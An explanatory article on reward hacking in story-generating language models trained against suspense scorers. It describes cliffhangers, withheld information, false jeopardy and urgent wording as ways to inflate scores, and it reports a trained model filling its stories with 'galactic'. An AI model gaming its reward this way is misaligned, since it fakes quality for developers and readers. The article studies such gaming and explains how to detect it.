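# How story generators exploit suspense rewards through cliffhangers, withheld information and false jeopardy

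## What suspense is and how a model is rewarded for it

Suspense is the tension a reader feels while an outcome that matters to them is uncertain and approaching. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write suspenseful fiction. The model writes, a suspense scorer rates the writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring writing becomes more likely. A suspense scorer is any automatic method that assigns a text a number for suspense, whether by having another language model rate the text or by computing how hard the story is to predict. A high score does not guarantee that readers feel tension. A model can raise its score by breaking off at a cliffhanger, opening threads it never resolves, hinting at facts it never supplies, or staging danger that cannot affect the outcome. Researchers call this reward hacking, or exploitation.

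Take two children crossing a frozen reservoir. In one version the danger is real and the story sees it through:

> The dam's sluices opened at four, and once the water dropped, the ice would have nothing under it. It was twelve minutes to four, they still had half the reservoir to cross, and her brother had stopped to tie his boot. "Leave it," Ines said. They were thirty metres from the bank when the siren went. The ice sagged and her brother dropped through to the waist. She lay flat and slid her scarf across until he had hold of it, and he came out without the boot.

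Here is the same crossing as a bare cliffhanger, with nothing after it:

> Ines and her brother had nearly reached the bank when something cracked behind them. She turned round, and what she saw made her scream.

And here it is with danger that means nothing:

> The ice groaned like a dying beast. Death waited under every step. Ines's heart hammered; one slip and they would both be lost for ever. Then they climbed the bank, as they did every afternoon, and looked back at the ice and the four inches of water beneath it.

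Readers of the complete crossing know what could go wrong, when, and to whom, and then learn what happens. The cut-off version raises a similar worry but ends before resolving it. In the shallow-water version, the most dramatic sentences describe a danger that never existed. A scorer that rewards mentions of cracking ice and hammering hearts could easily rank the complete crossing last of the three.

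### How the order of telling produces suspense

Brewer and Lichtenstein (1982), in *Stories Are to Entertain*, distinguish the order in which a story's events happen (the event structure) from the order in which the text presents them (the discourse structure). A writer can reorder or omit events, and what the reader feels depends on how the writer handles one important event. In their example, a sniper shoots a man called Charles through a window.

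If the text opens with the sniper waiting outside and then has Charles get up and walk slowly to the window, the reader is in suspense. The sniper's presence is what Brewer and Lichtenstein call an initiating event, one that could have significant consequences, good or bad, for a character. The writer introduces it early and delays the outcome with other material. The writer can tell the events in the order they happen, and Charles need not know that he is in danger, because only the reader has to feel the suspense.

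Suppose instead that the text opens with Charles dead and the police finding broken glass. The reader now feels curiosity, a wish to learn a fact they know is missing, usually about something that has already happened. To create surprise, the writer leaves out the sniper without hinting that anything is missing, so Charles walks to the window and falls dead. Surprise is the reader's response to an event that departs from what they expected, and it resolves when they reinterpret the earlier events in light of it.

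In this theory, a suspense story must contain both an initiating event and its outcome. Hoeken and van Vliet (2000), in *Suspense, curiosity, and surprise*, say that suspense works by postponing the outcome, but the cut-off crossing has no outcome to postpone. A story that hints at a secret its writer never settled has a similar defect, because it opens a curiosity structure but lacks the event that the reader is supposed to reconstruct.

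Brewer and Lichtenstein define stories as narratives whose main purpose is to entertain, and conclude that a theory of stories should be judged against readers' enjoyment rather than their comprehension or recall. They predicted that readers would prefer texts that create and resolve suspense to texts that leave it unresolved. To test this, they stopped readers at fixed points and asked for ratings. Suspense rose strongly through the stories designed to create it and dropped at the resolution, and readers preferred the resolved versions.

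One of those experiments is close to the problem of rewarding a story generator. As the University of Alberta's *Brewer & Lichtenstein (1981)* (2007) summarizes it, a district attorney named Sam Levine gets into his car for a 20-minute drive home while a man across the street starts a 10-minute timer on a bomb hidden inside. Sam takes a shortcut, stops to remove a rock from a wheel, gets home and walks indoors before the car explodes. Some readers got all four pages, some got the story without its last page, and some got a version with no bomb, in which Sam just drives home. Mean liking was 4.85 for the full story, 3.85 without the last page and 2.15 without the bomb. Mean ratings of whether the text was a story were 5.05, 2.75 and 2.45, in the same order.

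Removing the ending therefore lowered readers' liking by a full point, and they found the truncated thriller barely more of a story than an account of an uneventful commute. Yet they still liked it much better than the commute account. That preference matters for training because the usual algorithm compares each story with the others that the model has just written.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, since they treat it as a rule for choosing what to write. The policy writes a group of stories for each prompt, and the scorer gives each story a number, called the reward. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and changes the policy's weights to make the above-average stories more probable and the below-average ones less probable. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas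 and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for 200 steps, with 32 prompts and 16 stories per prompt at each step.

The quantity that drives the update is the advantage. For story i in a group of G stories,

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_G) / G

where r_i is the story's reward. Suppose the policy writes the three crossings above and a fourth story in which the children walk across and nothing happens, and suppose a scorer working from 0 to 100 gives them these invented rewards. The group mean is 60.

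| Story | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete crossing | 62 | +2 |
| Cut off at the scream | 78 | +18 |
| Shallow water | 74 | +14 |
| Uneventful walk | 26 | −34 |

The update mostly steers the policy away from uneventful walks, as the developer wanted, but it also favours the cut-off story nine times as strongly as the complete one. Suppose that after some training the policy has stopped writing uneventful walks, and the fourth story is another cut-off one that scores 78. The mean rises to 73. The scorer hasn't changed and the complete crossing still scores 62, but because the mean is higher, its advantage is now −11, and the algorithm makes stories like it less likely.

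The original version of this method, group relative policy optimization, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) keeps that division, while Baldo and colleagues drop it. The choice affects the size of the updates but not their direction, since a story above the mean stays above it. In both versions, the scorer gives the whole story one number, with no record of which sentence raised the score, so a gain has the same effect on the policy whether it comes from a better-built threat or a missing last page.

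A developer can also optimize against a scorer without training the model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N candidates, the scorer rates them, and the developer keeps the highest-rated one. With the rewards in the table, best-of-4 selects the cut-off story. Selection doesn't change the model's weights, so it can only pick out tricks that the model already sometimes produces, but a larger N makes it more likely that one will appear among the candidates.

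A system can also choose the candidate whose suspense score is closest to a target, rather than the highest. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes a story this way, one segment at a time. They trained a small model on suspense ratings of human-written stories to predict how much suspense the next segment should produce. A larger model writes six candidates, a third model rates the expected reader response to each from 0 to 100, and the system keeps the one closest to the prediction. If the target for the crossing were 60, the system would choose the complete version, which scored 62, over the cut-off one, which scored 78. Using a target removes the incentive to keep raising the score, but the system would still accept empty drama that scored 60.

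### Reward hacking and how to recognize it

A policy hacks its reward when it raises the score without improving what the developer meant the score to measure. Baldo and colleagues observed this in story writing. Their reward came from a preference reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of texts, and they checked progress on EQ-Bench, a separate creative-writing benchmark. When they trained on the reward alone, it kept rising, but the benchmark score rose to 58.9 and then fell to 54.8 by the last step. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In a parallel run, a language model inspected sample stories for bad habits that the reward seemed to encourage, and the training then penalized those habits. The habits it listed include stakes that escalate to cosmic scale and revelations that follow one another without pause.

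That is direct evidence that a story generator can hack a learned reward, and two of the habits resemble false jeopardy and mechanical withholding. But the list also includes repeated epilogues and sentimental summaries that continue long after the climax, which is nearly the opposite of a cliffhanger. The tricks that appear depend on the scorer, and this one had learned general preferences between stories rather than a preference for suspense in particular. The falling benchmark is also weaker evidence than falling reader ratings would be, because a language model does the scoring on EQ-Bench too. *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that EQ-Bench placed stories by leading models above fiction from *The New Yorker*.

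Rajendhran and colleagues encountered two more failures while training a story model on ratings from a judge model, a language model prompted to assess texts. Optimizing for the good qualities in their rubric systematically produced purple prose. Short outputs could also get inflated scores because they gave the judge fewer sentences in which to find faults. A model might similarly learn to avoid a weak ending by leaving the story unfinished, but they do not report this happening.

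Other direct evidence comes from tests of scorers that no model was being trained against. Matlin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?*, gave language models the materials from four psychology experiments. The models could identify a passage as suspenseful, but they misjudged how suspenseful it was and were much less reliable at the points where human ratings stopped rising and began to fall. Sui and colleagues add that judge models tend to reward surface signs of drama, such as urgent language, without checking whether the story withholds information. A policy trained to score well could exploit both weaknesses.

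Some conclusions about a suspense reward follow from how the scorer works and need no experiment. For example, a scorer that perfectly reproduces human suspense ratings for each page and reports their average would still reward a policy for deleting its endings. Readers' suspense drops at the resolution, so removing the resolving page raises the average.

No published study appears to have trained a policy on a suspense scorer alone and then reported cliffhangers, abandoned threads, vague hints and false jeopardy spreading through its stories. The expectation that these tactics would spread is inferred from the hacking that Baldo and colleagues observed and from the known weaknesses of suspense scorers. It is a strong expectation, but nobody has measured how soon each tactic would appear or how common it would become.

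Builders therefore need to tell exploitation from craft in their own systems. A tactic is exploitation when it raises the score but not the suspense reported by readers who finish the story. Readers need to finish because a hint with a fact behind it and a hint with nothing behind it can read the same on page two. In the bomb story, the two suspense versions share their first three pages, so cutting the fourth adds no suspense to the drive and is exploitation if it raises the score.

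The wording of the question also matters. In *Story Structure and Reader Affect in American and Hungarian Short Stories*, Brewer and Ohtsuka (1986) stopped readers after each fifth of a story and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how much anticipation, excitement or anxiety they felt at that point about what was still to come. That works well in the middle of a story. At the last line, it would inflate the score of a cliffhanger, because readers may still be tense when the story breaks off. Readers should know that no more is coming and then rate the suspense of the story as a whole.

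The test looks at effects because the presence of a device doesn't show that a story is exploiting the reward. If the complete version of the crossing stopped at the siren and the rest were printed as the next chapter, the result would be a good cliffhanger for a serial. The chapter break would look the same if the next chapter didn't exist, so an evaluator has to read on. Mysteries depend on withheld information. As Brewer and Lichtenstein point out, a typical mystery begins after the murder and withholds at least one crucial fact until very near the end, and a critic who judged stories only by how easy they are to understand would have to call the whole genre badly organized.

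Endings are harder to judge, because good literary stories often leave something open. Brewer and Ohtsuka gave 48 undergraduates a selection from twelve published stories. In Ray Bradbury's "Ylla", a jealous Martian husband apparently kills the first crew from Earth, but the text never confirms it. The story ranked third from last for completeness but third for liking. Ferenc Sánta's "The Nazis" ranked last for completeness and second from last for liking, despite having the second-highest average suspense. Across all twelve stories, completeness had no consistent effect on liking, while suspense and empathy with the characters were its best predictors. These rankings are rough, with only seven to nine readers per story, but they suggest that an unanswered question isn't always a fault. Sui and colleagues found that *New Yorker* stories tend to leave their questions partly open, while leading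 models resolve them almost at once. A blanket penalty on openness could therefore push a policy further from professional fiction.

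## Choosing a scorer: asking a model to rate suspense

The most direct way to score a story for suspense is to have a language model rate it numerically. The scorer can be a judge model or a preference reward model. Both score the text without working out how the story might end.

### What the two scorers read and return

A judge model receives instructions, a scale and some text, and returns a rating. The developer can supply the whole story or one segment at a time, ask for reasons before the rating, or show the judge two stories and ask which is more suspenseful. This method requires no training, and the developer can redefine suspense by editing the prompt.

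The judge may not follow the definition, though. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that, in two families of small models, post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, left the models with no stable meaning for "more creative" when they judged stories. The trained judges also favoured longer stories and stories in one of the two prompt positions. A developer who asks which of two stories is "more suspenseful" should at least check that swapping their order doesn't change the answer.

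A preference reward model receives a writing prompt and one story, and returns a single number with no explanation. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, built theirs by adding one layer to a language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a score. They trained it on pairs of stories with the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If stories A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

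P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability for the story that people chose. If the chosen story leads by 2, the loss for that pair is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, so a confident mistake leads to a much larger correction.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own. This isn't a problem for the training loop, which compares each story with the group's mean. But a developer who wants a moderate level of suspense must first find out which scores correspond to it.

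The formula also has no term for suspense. The score reflects whatever led people to choose one story over another, so a suspense scorer needs pairs in which people picked the more suspenseful story. Fein and colleagues used Reddit votes instead. They read 50 of their pairs and noticed that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. A model trained on such votes may reward surprise rather than suspense.

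### Four suspense experiments with models as readers

The most thorough test of judge models on suspense comes from Matlin and colleagues, who reran four psychology experiments with language models in place of the human participants:

- Gerrig and Bernardo's experiment used versions of passages from a James Bond novel, which people rated from 1 to 7.
- Brewer and Ohtsuka's experiment used American and Hungarian short stories, with a rating at each of five points.
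- Delatorre and colleagues wrote a story in 12 segments about an eight-year-old boy waiting for a liver transplant. They varied whether it ended well, whether readers knew the ending in advance, and whether the prose was journalistic or novelistic.
- Lehne and Koelsch's experiment used a shortened version of E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", which people rated in 65 segments as they read.

The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to DeepSeek-V3 and got nearly the same instructions as the original participants. They received the Bond passages whole and the other stories one segment at a time. Each new prompt included the earlier segments and the ratings the model had already given, but nothing that came later in the story. Matlin and colleagues ran each test three times and compared the model's average rating with the human average.

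The researchers first divided each scale at its midpoint and checked whether the model's rating and the average human rating fell on the same side. For the Bond passages they always did, but every average human rating was above the midpoint, so a scorer that always answered 7 would have done equally well. In the other three experiments, the models' mean accuracy was 74% on Brewer and Ohtsuka's stories, 69% on the transplant story and 81% on "The Sandman".

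Matlin and colleagues describe this as agreement of 78% or above, but that figure is an F1 score, which doesn't count correctly identified calm passages. On "The Sandman", Llama 2 7B had an accuracy of 83% and an F1 score of 0.91. A scorer that called every segment suspenseful would get the same two figures if 83% of the segments were suspenseful. Yet Llama 2's accuracy was above the average for all the models.

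Some of the others did better, and the results suggest that a judge can usually recognize a suspenseful passage. That ability is of limited use for a reward, because the scorer has to compare how suspenseful the stories are. Once the policy has stopped writing uneventful walks across the ice, every story in a group contains some danger. If the scorer labels them all suspenseful, they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

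The models were much weaker at that task. Their ratings were often well above or below the human average, and larger models tended to come closer, but not consistently. The models were better at telling whether suspense rose or fell from one segment to the next, but they became substantially less reliable at the points where it changed direction. These turns often come when a threat takes hold or goes away, so a scorer that misses them may fail to distinguish a resolution from a further delay.

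Part of the gap could be ordinary disagreement among readers. The original studies supplied only average ratings, so Matlin and colleagues couldn't compare the models' errors with those of a typical human reader.

They also found that the models missed suspense in passages that were tense only because of what had happened earlier. In the reservoir story, for example, "her brother had stopped to tie his boot" is alarming only because the sluices open at four and the children are still on the ice. Matlin and colleagues suspected that their prompt had encouraged the models to rate each segment in isolation, but adding the words "in relation to the storyline so far" made no significant difference.

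### Eleven ways to damage a story

To find out what the ratings depended on, Matlin and colleagues altered the Bond passages and the transplant story in 11 ways and had the models rate them again. The last column of the table gives the most obvious reason, if any, why a human reader might feel less suspense.

| Alteration | Change to the text | Why suspense might fall |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | Pairs of words trade places | Passages can become nonsense |
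| Shuffled sentences | Sentences appear in a new order | Threats and outcomes come apart |
| Cipher | Each letter moves three places along the alphabet, and the prompt explains this | Readers must decode every word |
| Antonyms | Up to 50 words per passage become their opposites | The stakes may reverse |
| Synonyms | One to ten words per passage change | The wording becomes awkward |
| Related words | Words give way to others that appear in similar contexts | The meaning becomes garbled |
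| Typos | Up to ten characters per sentence become random | Reading takes more effort |
| Removed context | Sentences disappear according to a sentiment score | The stakes may disappear |
| Distractions | An irrelevant remark appears every five sentences | The story keeps stopping |
| New names | Characters get different names | No obvious reason |
| Lookalike characters | Letters give way to near-identical symbols | No obvious reason |

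Some of these changes seriously weaken the suspense. The published example of removed context leaves out the statement that the boy might not survive the wait, and in the antonym example his condition becomes "noncritical". Yet for most alterations, the models' average rating moved by less than a point in either direction. Some alterations raised the ratings of the transplant story, especially the new names and the irrelevant remarks. Matlin and colleagues conclude that the models seem to rely on cues within each segment instead of building an understanding of the story.

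No people rated the altered texts, which is an important gap in the experiment. Matlin and colleagues only expected human ratings to fall, reasoning that readers who struggle with the words have less attention left for predicting what will happen. That is a safe prediction for scrambled words but a poor one for the new names, since a sick boy called Alex is no less worrying than a sick boy called Robert.

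A rating can also stay steady for several reasons. A capable model might decode the cipher or put the sentences back in order and then correctly rate the original story, while a poor one might rate everything highly. The passages that were tense only in context are better evidence that the models follow local cues, because the models' ratings of those passages were compared with people's ratings.

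The models in these four experiments are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the work with current ones. The closest newer check is by Li and colleagues, whose story system steers towards a target level of suspense. In their test, GPT-5.4-mini's ratings broadly agreed with those of ten readers, although differences of less than 10 points out of 100 were hard to detect. Newer judges may well follow readers more closely than Llama 2 did, but agreement on ordinary stories doesn't show how a judge will rate stories that a policy has shaped to score well with it.

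### How urgent wording earns a reward

If a rating follows cues inside a passage, the policy can raise it by changing the wording and leaving the plot alone. Compare a sentence from the reservoir story with a possible replacement:

> It was twelve minutes to four, they still had half the reservoir to cross, and her brother had stopped to tie his boot.

> Ines's breath caught. Something was wrong, terribly wrong. Every second counted now, and her brother had stopped.

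The first version includes a deadline, a distance and a delay, so readers can work out the danger themselves. The second uses frightening language that would fit equally well into a story with no sluices. A judge that relies on local cues could easily rate the second version higher, which would be consistent with the preference for urgent language that Sui and colleagues describe.

Urgent wording is also easier for a policy to discover, because a phrase like "Every second counted" can earn a reward anywhere. The boot creates suspense only if an earlier sentence has established the deadline, so the policy must write both in the same story to earn a reward for the combination. The prose should therefore become more urgent before the plots improve.

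Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found direct evidence that wording can raise a rating without any supporting meaning. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes his 2026 tests of OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

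The models consistently rated nonsense above the plain text. One of the most extreme versions, which included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", received a high rating. Turning on the models' reasoning features did not remove the effect. Nonsense could also change how the models evaluated an argument, for better or worse.

These tests concern the literary quality of texts only a few sentences long, so they don't show that a judge would make the same mistake when rating the suspense of a complete story. The news report gives no scores or sample sizes, so the size of the effect is unclear. Even so, the tests show the same weakness in models much newer than Matlin and colleagues'. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), similarly reported that language models overrated the profundity of statements, including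 some that only sounded profound. Putting examples in the prompt corrected this in GPT-4 but didn't enable the other models to detect the nonsense.

Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to describe some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and he suspected that OpenAI had modified the model to recognize them. If so, the change didn't remove the broader effect. Penalizing particular phrases in a suspense reward could fail in the same way, since a policy can find others.

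Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, told AFP, the news agency that published the report, that people may not be so different from models. Individual readers can indeed fall for portentous prose too. But Shevlin added that processes with little human oversight could be "ripe for exploitation", and reinforcement learning normally has little. The 200-step run by Baldo and colleagues scored 102,400 stories, far more than any developer would read.

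### How often story scorers match human choices

Three recent tests measure how often a scorer picks the story that people preferred. They test general quality, with no separate category for suspense, but they give an idea of how much error to expect.

Fein and colleagues took their pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt. Both stories in a pair needed at least ten upvotes. The winner had to have clearly more votes despite being posted later, so that its lead didn't come from having had longer to collect them. Winners tended to be longer, so they removed pairs until the longer story won about as often as the shorter one. Without that step, a reward model trained on over a million pairs learned to choose the longer story in most cases.

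In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) set a harder task with StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 items in which the scorer must pick the preferred story out of four. The labels are not fully independent of language models' judgments, because four models first ranked the stories and people then checked the result. People made the decision themselves only when the models strongly disagreed.

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters. Its best scorer was a generative reward model, which reads two stories together, writes an analysis and then picks the better one.

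| Test | Items | Chance | Best untrained judge | Best trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | 2,480 pairs | 50% | 73% | 78% |
| Xia and colleagues | 1,133 groups of four | 25% | 66.3% | 75.0% |
| Li, Lei and colleagues | 500 pairs | 50% | 62.0% | 68.3% |

Training on story preferences helps in all three, but it doesn't make every reward model reliable. Li, Lei and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry models on their data, and the best of them matched the screenwriters' preferences only 54.1% of the time. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. In StoryRMB, several general-purpose reward models scored below the 25% expected by chance, and one scored 14.9%. These models must have been giving higher scores for features that made people reject a story.

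Prompted judges can be inconsistent as well. To collect training examples, Li, Lei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare over 4,000 pairs of stories that screenwriters had already labelled, showing it each pair in both orders. They kept only the pairs, about 1,400, for which Gemini's answer was the same both times and matched the screenwriter's label.

Asking for reasons doesn't reliably help either. Fein and colleagues found that a generative reward model's accuracy fell to 72% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Among untrained judges, however, explanations that discussed the plot tended to accompany correct choices. This fits the concern about local cues, but it doesn't show that asking a judge to discuss the plot would make it more accurate.

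For a developer, the kinds of mistakes a scorer makes matter more than its accuracy. Suppose two scorers each agree with people on 78% of story pairs. One makes random mistakes, which slow training but mostly cancel out over thousands of stories. The other is wrong whenever the worse story contains more screaming, so every update will push the policy towards screaming.

A scorer can also be less accurate on a model's stories than on human ones. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to pick the best and worst for each prompt. They then asked 46 people to choose between the two. People preferred the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time, a small advantage for stories from opposite ends of the ranking. The best prompted judge did no better than chance.

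An imperfect scorer can still improve a story model. Li, Lei and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter story model with their generative reward model, which agreed with screenwriters only about two-thirds of the time. They picked one story at random from each group as a reference, then gave the others +1 if the reward model judged them better and −1 if it judged them worse. On 300 new prompts, human evaluators preferred the trained model's stories to those it had written before reinforcement learning 72.4% of the time, and to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time.

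This is the best evidence for using a direct rating as a reward, but the task was harder to exploit than free storytelling would be. The model wrote a continuation from character profiles, earlier events and an outline of what had to happen next. It couldn't raise its reward by inventing a threat without departing from the outline, and the judge also checked whether the story followed it. The evaluators compared the stories for overall quality, so their preferences don't show whether suspense improved.

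### When a direct rating is good enough

A direct rating is useful for sorting drafts that nobody has optimized against it. The model can pick out the flat stories in a large collection or show an author roughly where tension rises and falls. It can also choose among a few candidates if a person reads the winner. In these cases, a mistaken rating affects one story. Large differences in ratings are more trustworthy than small ones.

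A model's suspense rating should not be the only reward in a long training run. Each mistake in the rating affects the policy over and over, and the stories soon become so similar that small differences in the rating decide which ones the policy learns from. The rating also should not decide whether an ending works, because the models in Matlin and colleagues' experiments did poorly at the points where suspense changes direction.

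Before using a judge even as part of a reward, a developer can test it for the loophole. The developer takes a story with a real threat and deletes the sentence that establishes it, such as the one about the sluices. The rating for the boot should fall. The developer then restores the sentence and adds urgent wording elsewhere without changing any events. If the rating hardly moves after the deletion but rises with the urgent wording, the policy will learn to add such wording. The developer should repeat the test on the policy's own stories during training, and have people rate both versions too rather than guess how readers would respond.

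## Choosing a scorer: computing suspense from predicted outcomes

A scorer can also measure how uncertain a story's outcome is instead of rating the text itself. A forecaster, usually a language model, reads part of the story and predicts what will happen. It updates its prediction as it reads more, and a formula turns the predictions into a suspense score. Frightening words should not raise the score unless they change the forecast, so adding a phrase like "Every second counted" is no longer an easy way to gain reward. But the policy can now raise its score by causing the forecaster to make wrong predictions.

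### Suspense as the variance of the next belief

The usual definition comes from economics. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, modelled an audience that enjoys changes in its own beliefs, whether it is watching a tennis match or reading a murder mystery. Take one question, such as whether Ines's brother will get off the ice alive, and let p be the probability that a reader gives to "yes". For this question,

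suspense = E[(p_next − p_now)²]

surprise = (p_now − p_before)²

p_before, p_now and p_next are the reader's beliefs after the previous, current and next sentences. E is the average over possible next sentences, weighted by how likely the reader considers each one. Suspense is therefore the variance of the reader's next belief, and surprise is the size of the change from p_before to p_now.

Suppose the reader gives the brother a 70% chance when he stops to tie his boot. There is a 75% chance that he ties it quickly and runs, which would raise the reader's belief to 80%, and a 25% chance that the siren sounds, which would lower it to 40%. The suspense is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.3², or 0.03, whichever happens. The surprise is 0.01 if he runs and 0.09 if the siren sounds.

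A scorer can calculate surprise from the story as written, but suspense also depends on sentences that the author could have written and didn't. Ely and colleagues could easily find the alternatives in tennis, where each point has only two possible winners, but for a story, a language model has to generate them.

The formula also leaves out how much the outcome matters. A reader can be equally unsure whether the boy will live and whether his scarf is blue. Ely and colleagues weight some outcomes more than others to account for this, and they note that an audience with nothing at stake can feel little suspense. A developer who uses the formula has to supply the weights or choose a question whose answer matters to the reader.

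*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) found that the definition helped to explain people's reports of suspense in an experiment based on blackjack. However, stories don't have known odds as card games do.

### How much suspense one question can supply

A rational reader cannot expect their own belief to rise. If they did, they would already have raised it. The average of p_next must therefore equal p_now, and expanding the square gives

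E[(p_next − p_now)²] = E[p_next²] − p_now²

When the scorer adds this up over a whole story, each sentence's p_next is the following sentence's p_now, so all the terms in the middle cancel. What remains is

expected total = E[p_end²] − p_start² = p_start(1 − p_start) − E[p_end(1 − p_end)]

The quantity p(1 − p) measures uncertainty. It is 0.25 at 50% and zero when the reader is sure. The expected total of the squared changes is thus the uncertainty that the story removes. A 50-50 question yields 0.25 if the story settles it and nothing if the reader's belief never moves. If the story leaves the reader at either 20% or 80%, it yields 0.09. (Ely and colleagues add up the changes for every possible answer, so a yes-or-no question gives twice these figures in their paper.)

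They call the starting uncertainty a "budget of variance". An author can use it up in one scene or spread it over the whole book, but can't add to it without raising a new question. This seems to be a good defence against cliffhangers. An author who always ended with the question still at 50-50 would score zero in total, because readers who knew the habit would stop reacting to developments that never led anywhere.

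The limit applies to the average over all the ways the story might have gone, so a single story can exceed it. If the reader's belief moves from 50% to 90%, then to 10% and finally to 100%, the squared changes add up to 1.61, more than six times the limit. Rational readers rarely encounter such a story, because when they are 90% sure, they are right nine times out of ten.

Ely and colleagues imagine a crime writer, Mrs. X, who plants strong evidence against the butler and is then tempted to reveal in the last chapter that the maid did it. If she does this in every book, her readers stop believing the early clues, and their beliefs about who did it don't change until the final paragraph. To keep her twists surprising, she has to write some books in which the butler did it.

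A policy in training has the same incentive but doesn't face the same penalty. The developer normally trains the forecaster once and then keeps it fixed, so its predictions don't adjust to the policy's patterns. It will give the butler as high a probability of guilt in the thousandth story as in the first, and for the same reason it may keep reacting to repeated false alarms.

Ely and colleagues also change the arithmetic before adding up the suspense. With a plain sum, a dull novel that names the murderer in one chapter and has no other developments would score as highly as one that releases its clues gradually. They therefore apply a function that gives diminishing returns to large changes, and their standard choice is the square root. If a story settles a 50-50 question in T equally suspenseful steps, the total becomes

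T × √(0.25 / T) = 0.5 × √T

One step now scores 0.5, four steps score 1 and a hundred steps score 5. This rewards gradual revelation but removes the fixed limit, since a story with more steps can always score higher. Ely and colleagues call this feature "unappealing" and suggest dividing the total by √T. A developer who scores stories sentence by sentence should do the same, because the total would otherwise reward the policy for writing longer stories with smaller developments.

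### Forecasters that break the limit

This arithmetic does not apply to a forecaster that forgets or misjudges. A model might forget that the sluices open at four, lower its estimate of the danger, and raise it again when Ines looks at her watch. The scorer then counts one piece of information more than once. A forecaster that is too confident in both directions will also produce larger swings than the story justifies.

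A developer can use the same identity to check whether beliefs come from rational updating. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains the test. For each of many sequences of beliefs, the tester calculates the total movement and subtracts the reduction in uncertainty. If the average difference reliably differs from zero, the updating was not rational. The tester doesn't need to know the true probabilities, which makes the method practical for fiction.

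Current models fail this test in at least one field. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose experiments in areas such as protein design. The models' beliefs moved too much in response to new data, especially at the first step. Choosing experiments differs greatly from reading fiction, and another model inferred these beliefs from the written reasoning. Akke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models that forecast real events had the opposite fault and changed their initial beliefs too little. A developer should therefore test the chosen forecaster on stories before assuming either fault.

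Sampling error can push the total past the limit even when the forecaster is sound. Suppose the forecaster generates 100 endings after each sentence and uses the share in which the brother survives as p. If the true figure stays at 50%, each estimate has a standard error of five percentage points, and the expected squared difference between two neighbouring estimates is 0.005. After 50 sentences in which nothing happens, the total comes to 0.25, as much as a fully settled question should produce. Akke and colleagues found and corrected for a similar bias in the standard tests that can make a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact. A suspense scorer needs a correction too, because otherwise the policy can raise its score by padding the story.

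### Uncertainty reduction over story representations

Wilmot and Keller (2020), in *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation*, adapted the formula so that nobody has to choose a question. Their model turns each sentence, together with the story before it, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then considers many possible next sentences. If e_now is the current embedding, and possible sentence i has embedding e_i and probability P_i, the score is

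U = P_1 × (e_now − e_1)² + P_2 × (e_now − e_2)² + …

The score is high when the likely next sentences would take the story far from where it is now. Absolute differences matched human ratings of suspense better than squared ones.

To test the measure, Wilmot and Keller took 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts, each 25 to 75 sentences long. Five people read each story one sentence at a time and marked whether the dramatic tension had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Wilmot and Keller added up each reader's marks to get a curve and compared it with the model's scores. The average rank correlation was 0.710 between the model and a reader, and 0.711 between two readers, so the model's scores matched the readers' curves about as well as those curves matched each other. Measures of surprise reached only about 0.5. On a separate set of stories, simple measures of how much the wording changed had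 correlations close to zero.

This is the best published match between a forecasting scorer and people's sentence-by-sentence ratings, but it doesn't show that the measure would make a good reward. Wilmot and Keller calculated each correlation within a single story, so the result concerns where a story is most suspenseful. They did not test whether the measure can rank different stories, which a reward must do.

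The readers' curves also tended to rise for most of the story and then flatten or dip near the end, so any score that climbs steadily from the first sentence might match them fairly well. Wilmot and Keller list no baseline that uses the sentence's position in the story, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from this general trend. In a second test, on film synopses, their best version was slightly further from the major turning points than a baseline that used only the positions recommended by screenwriting theory.

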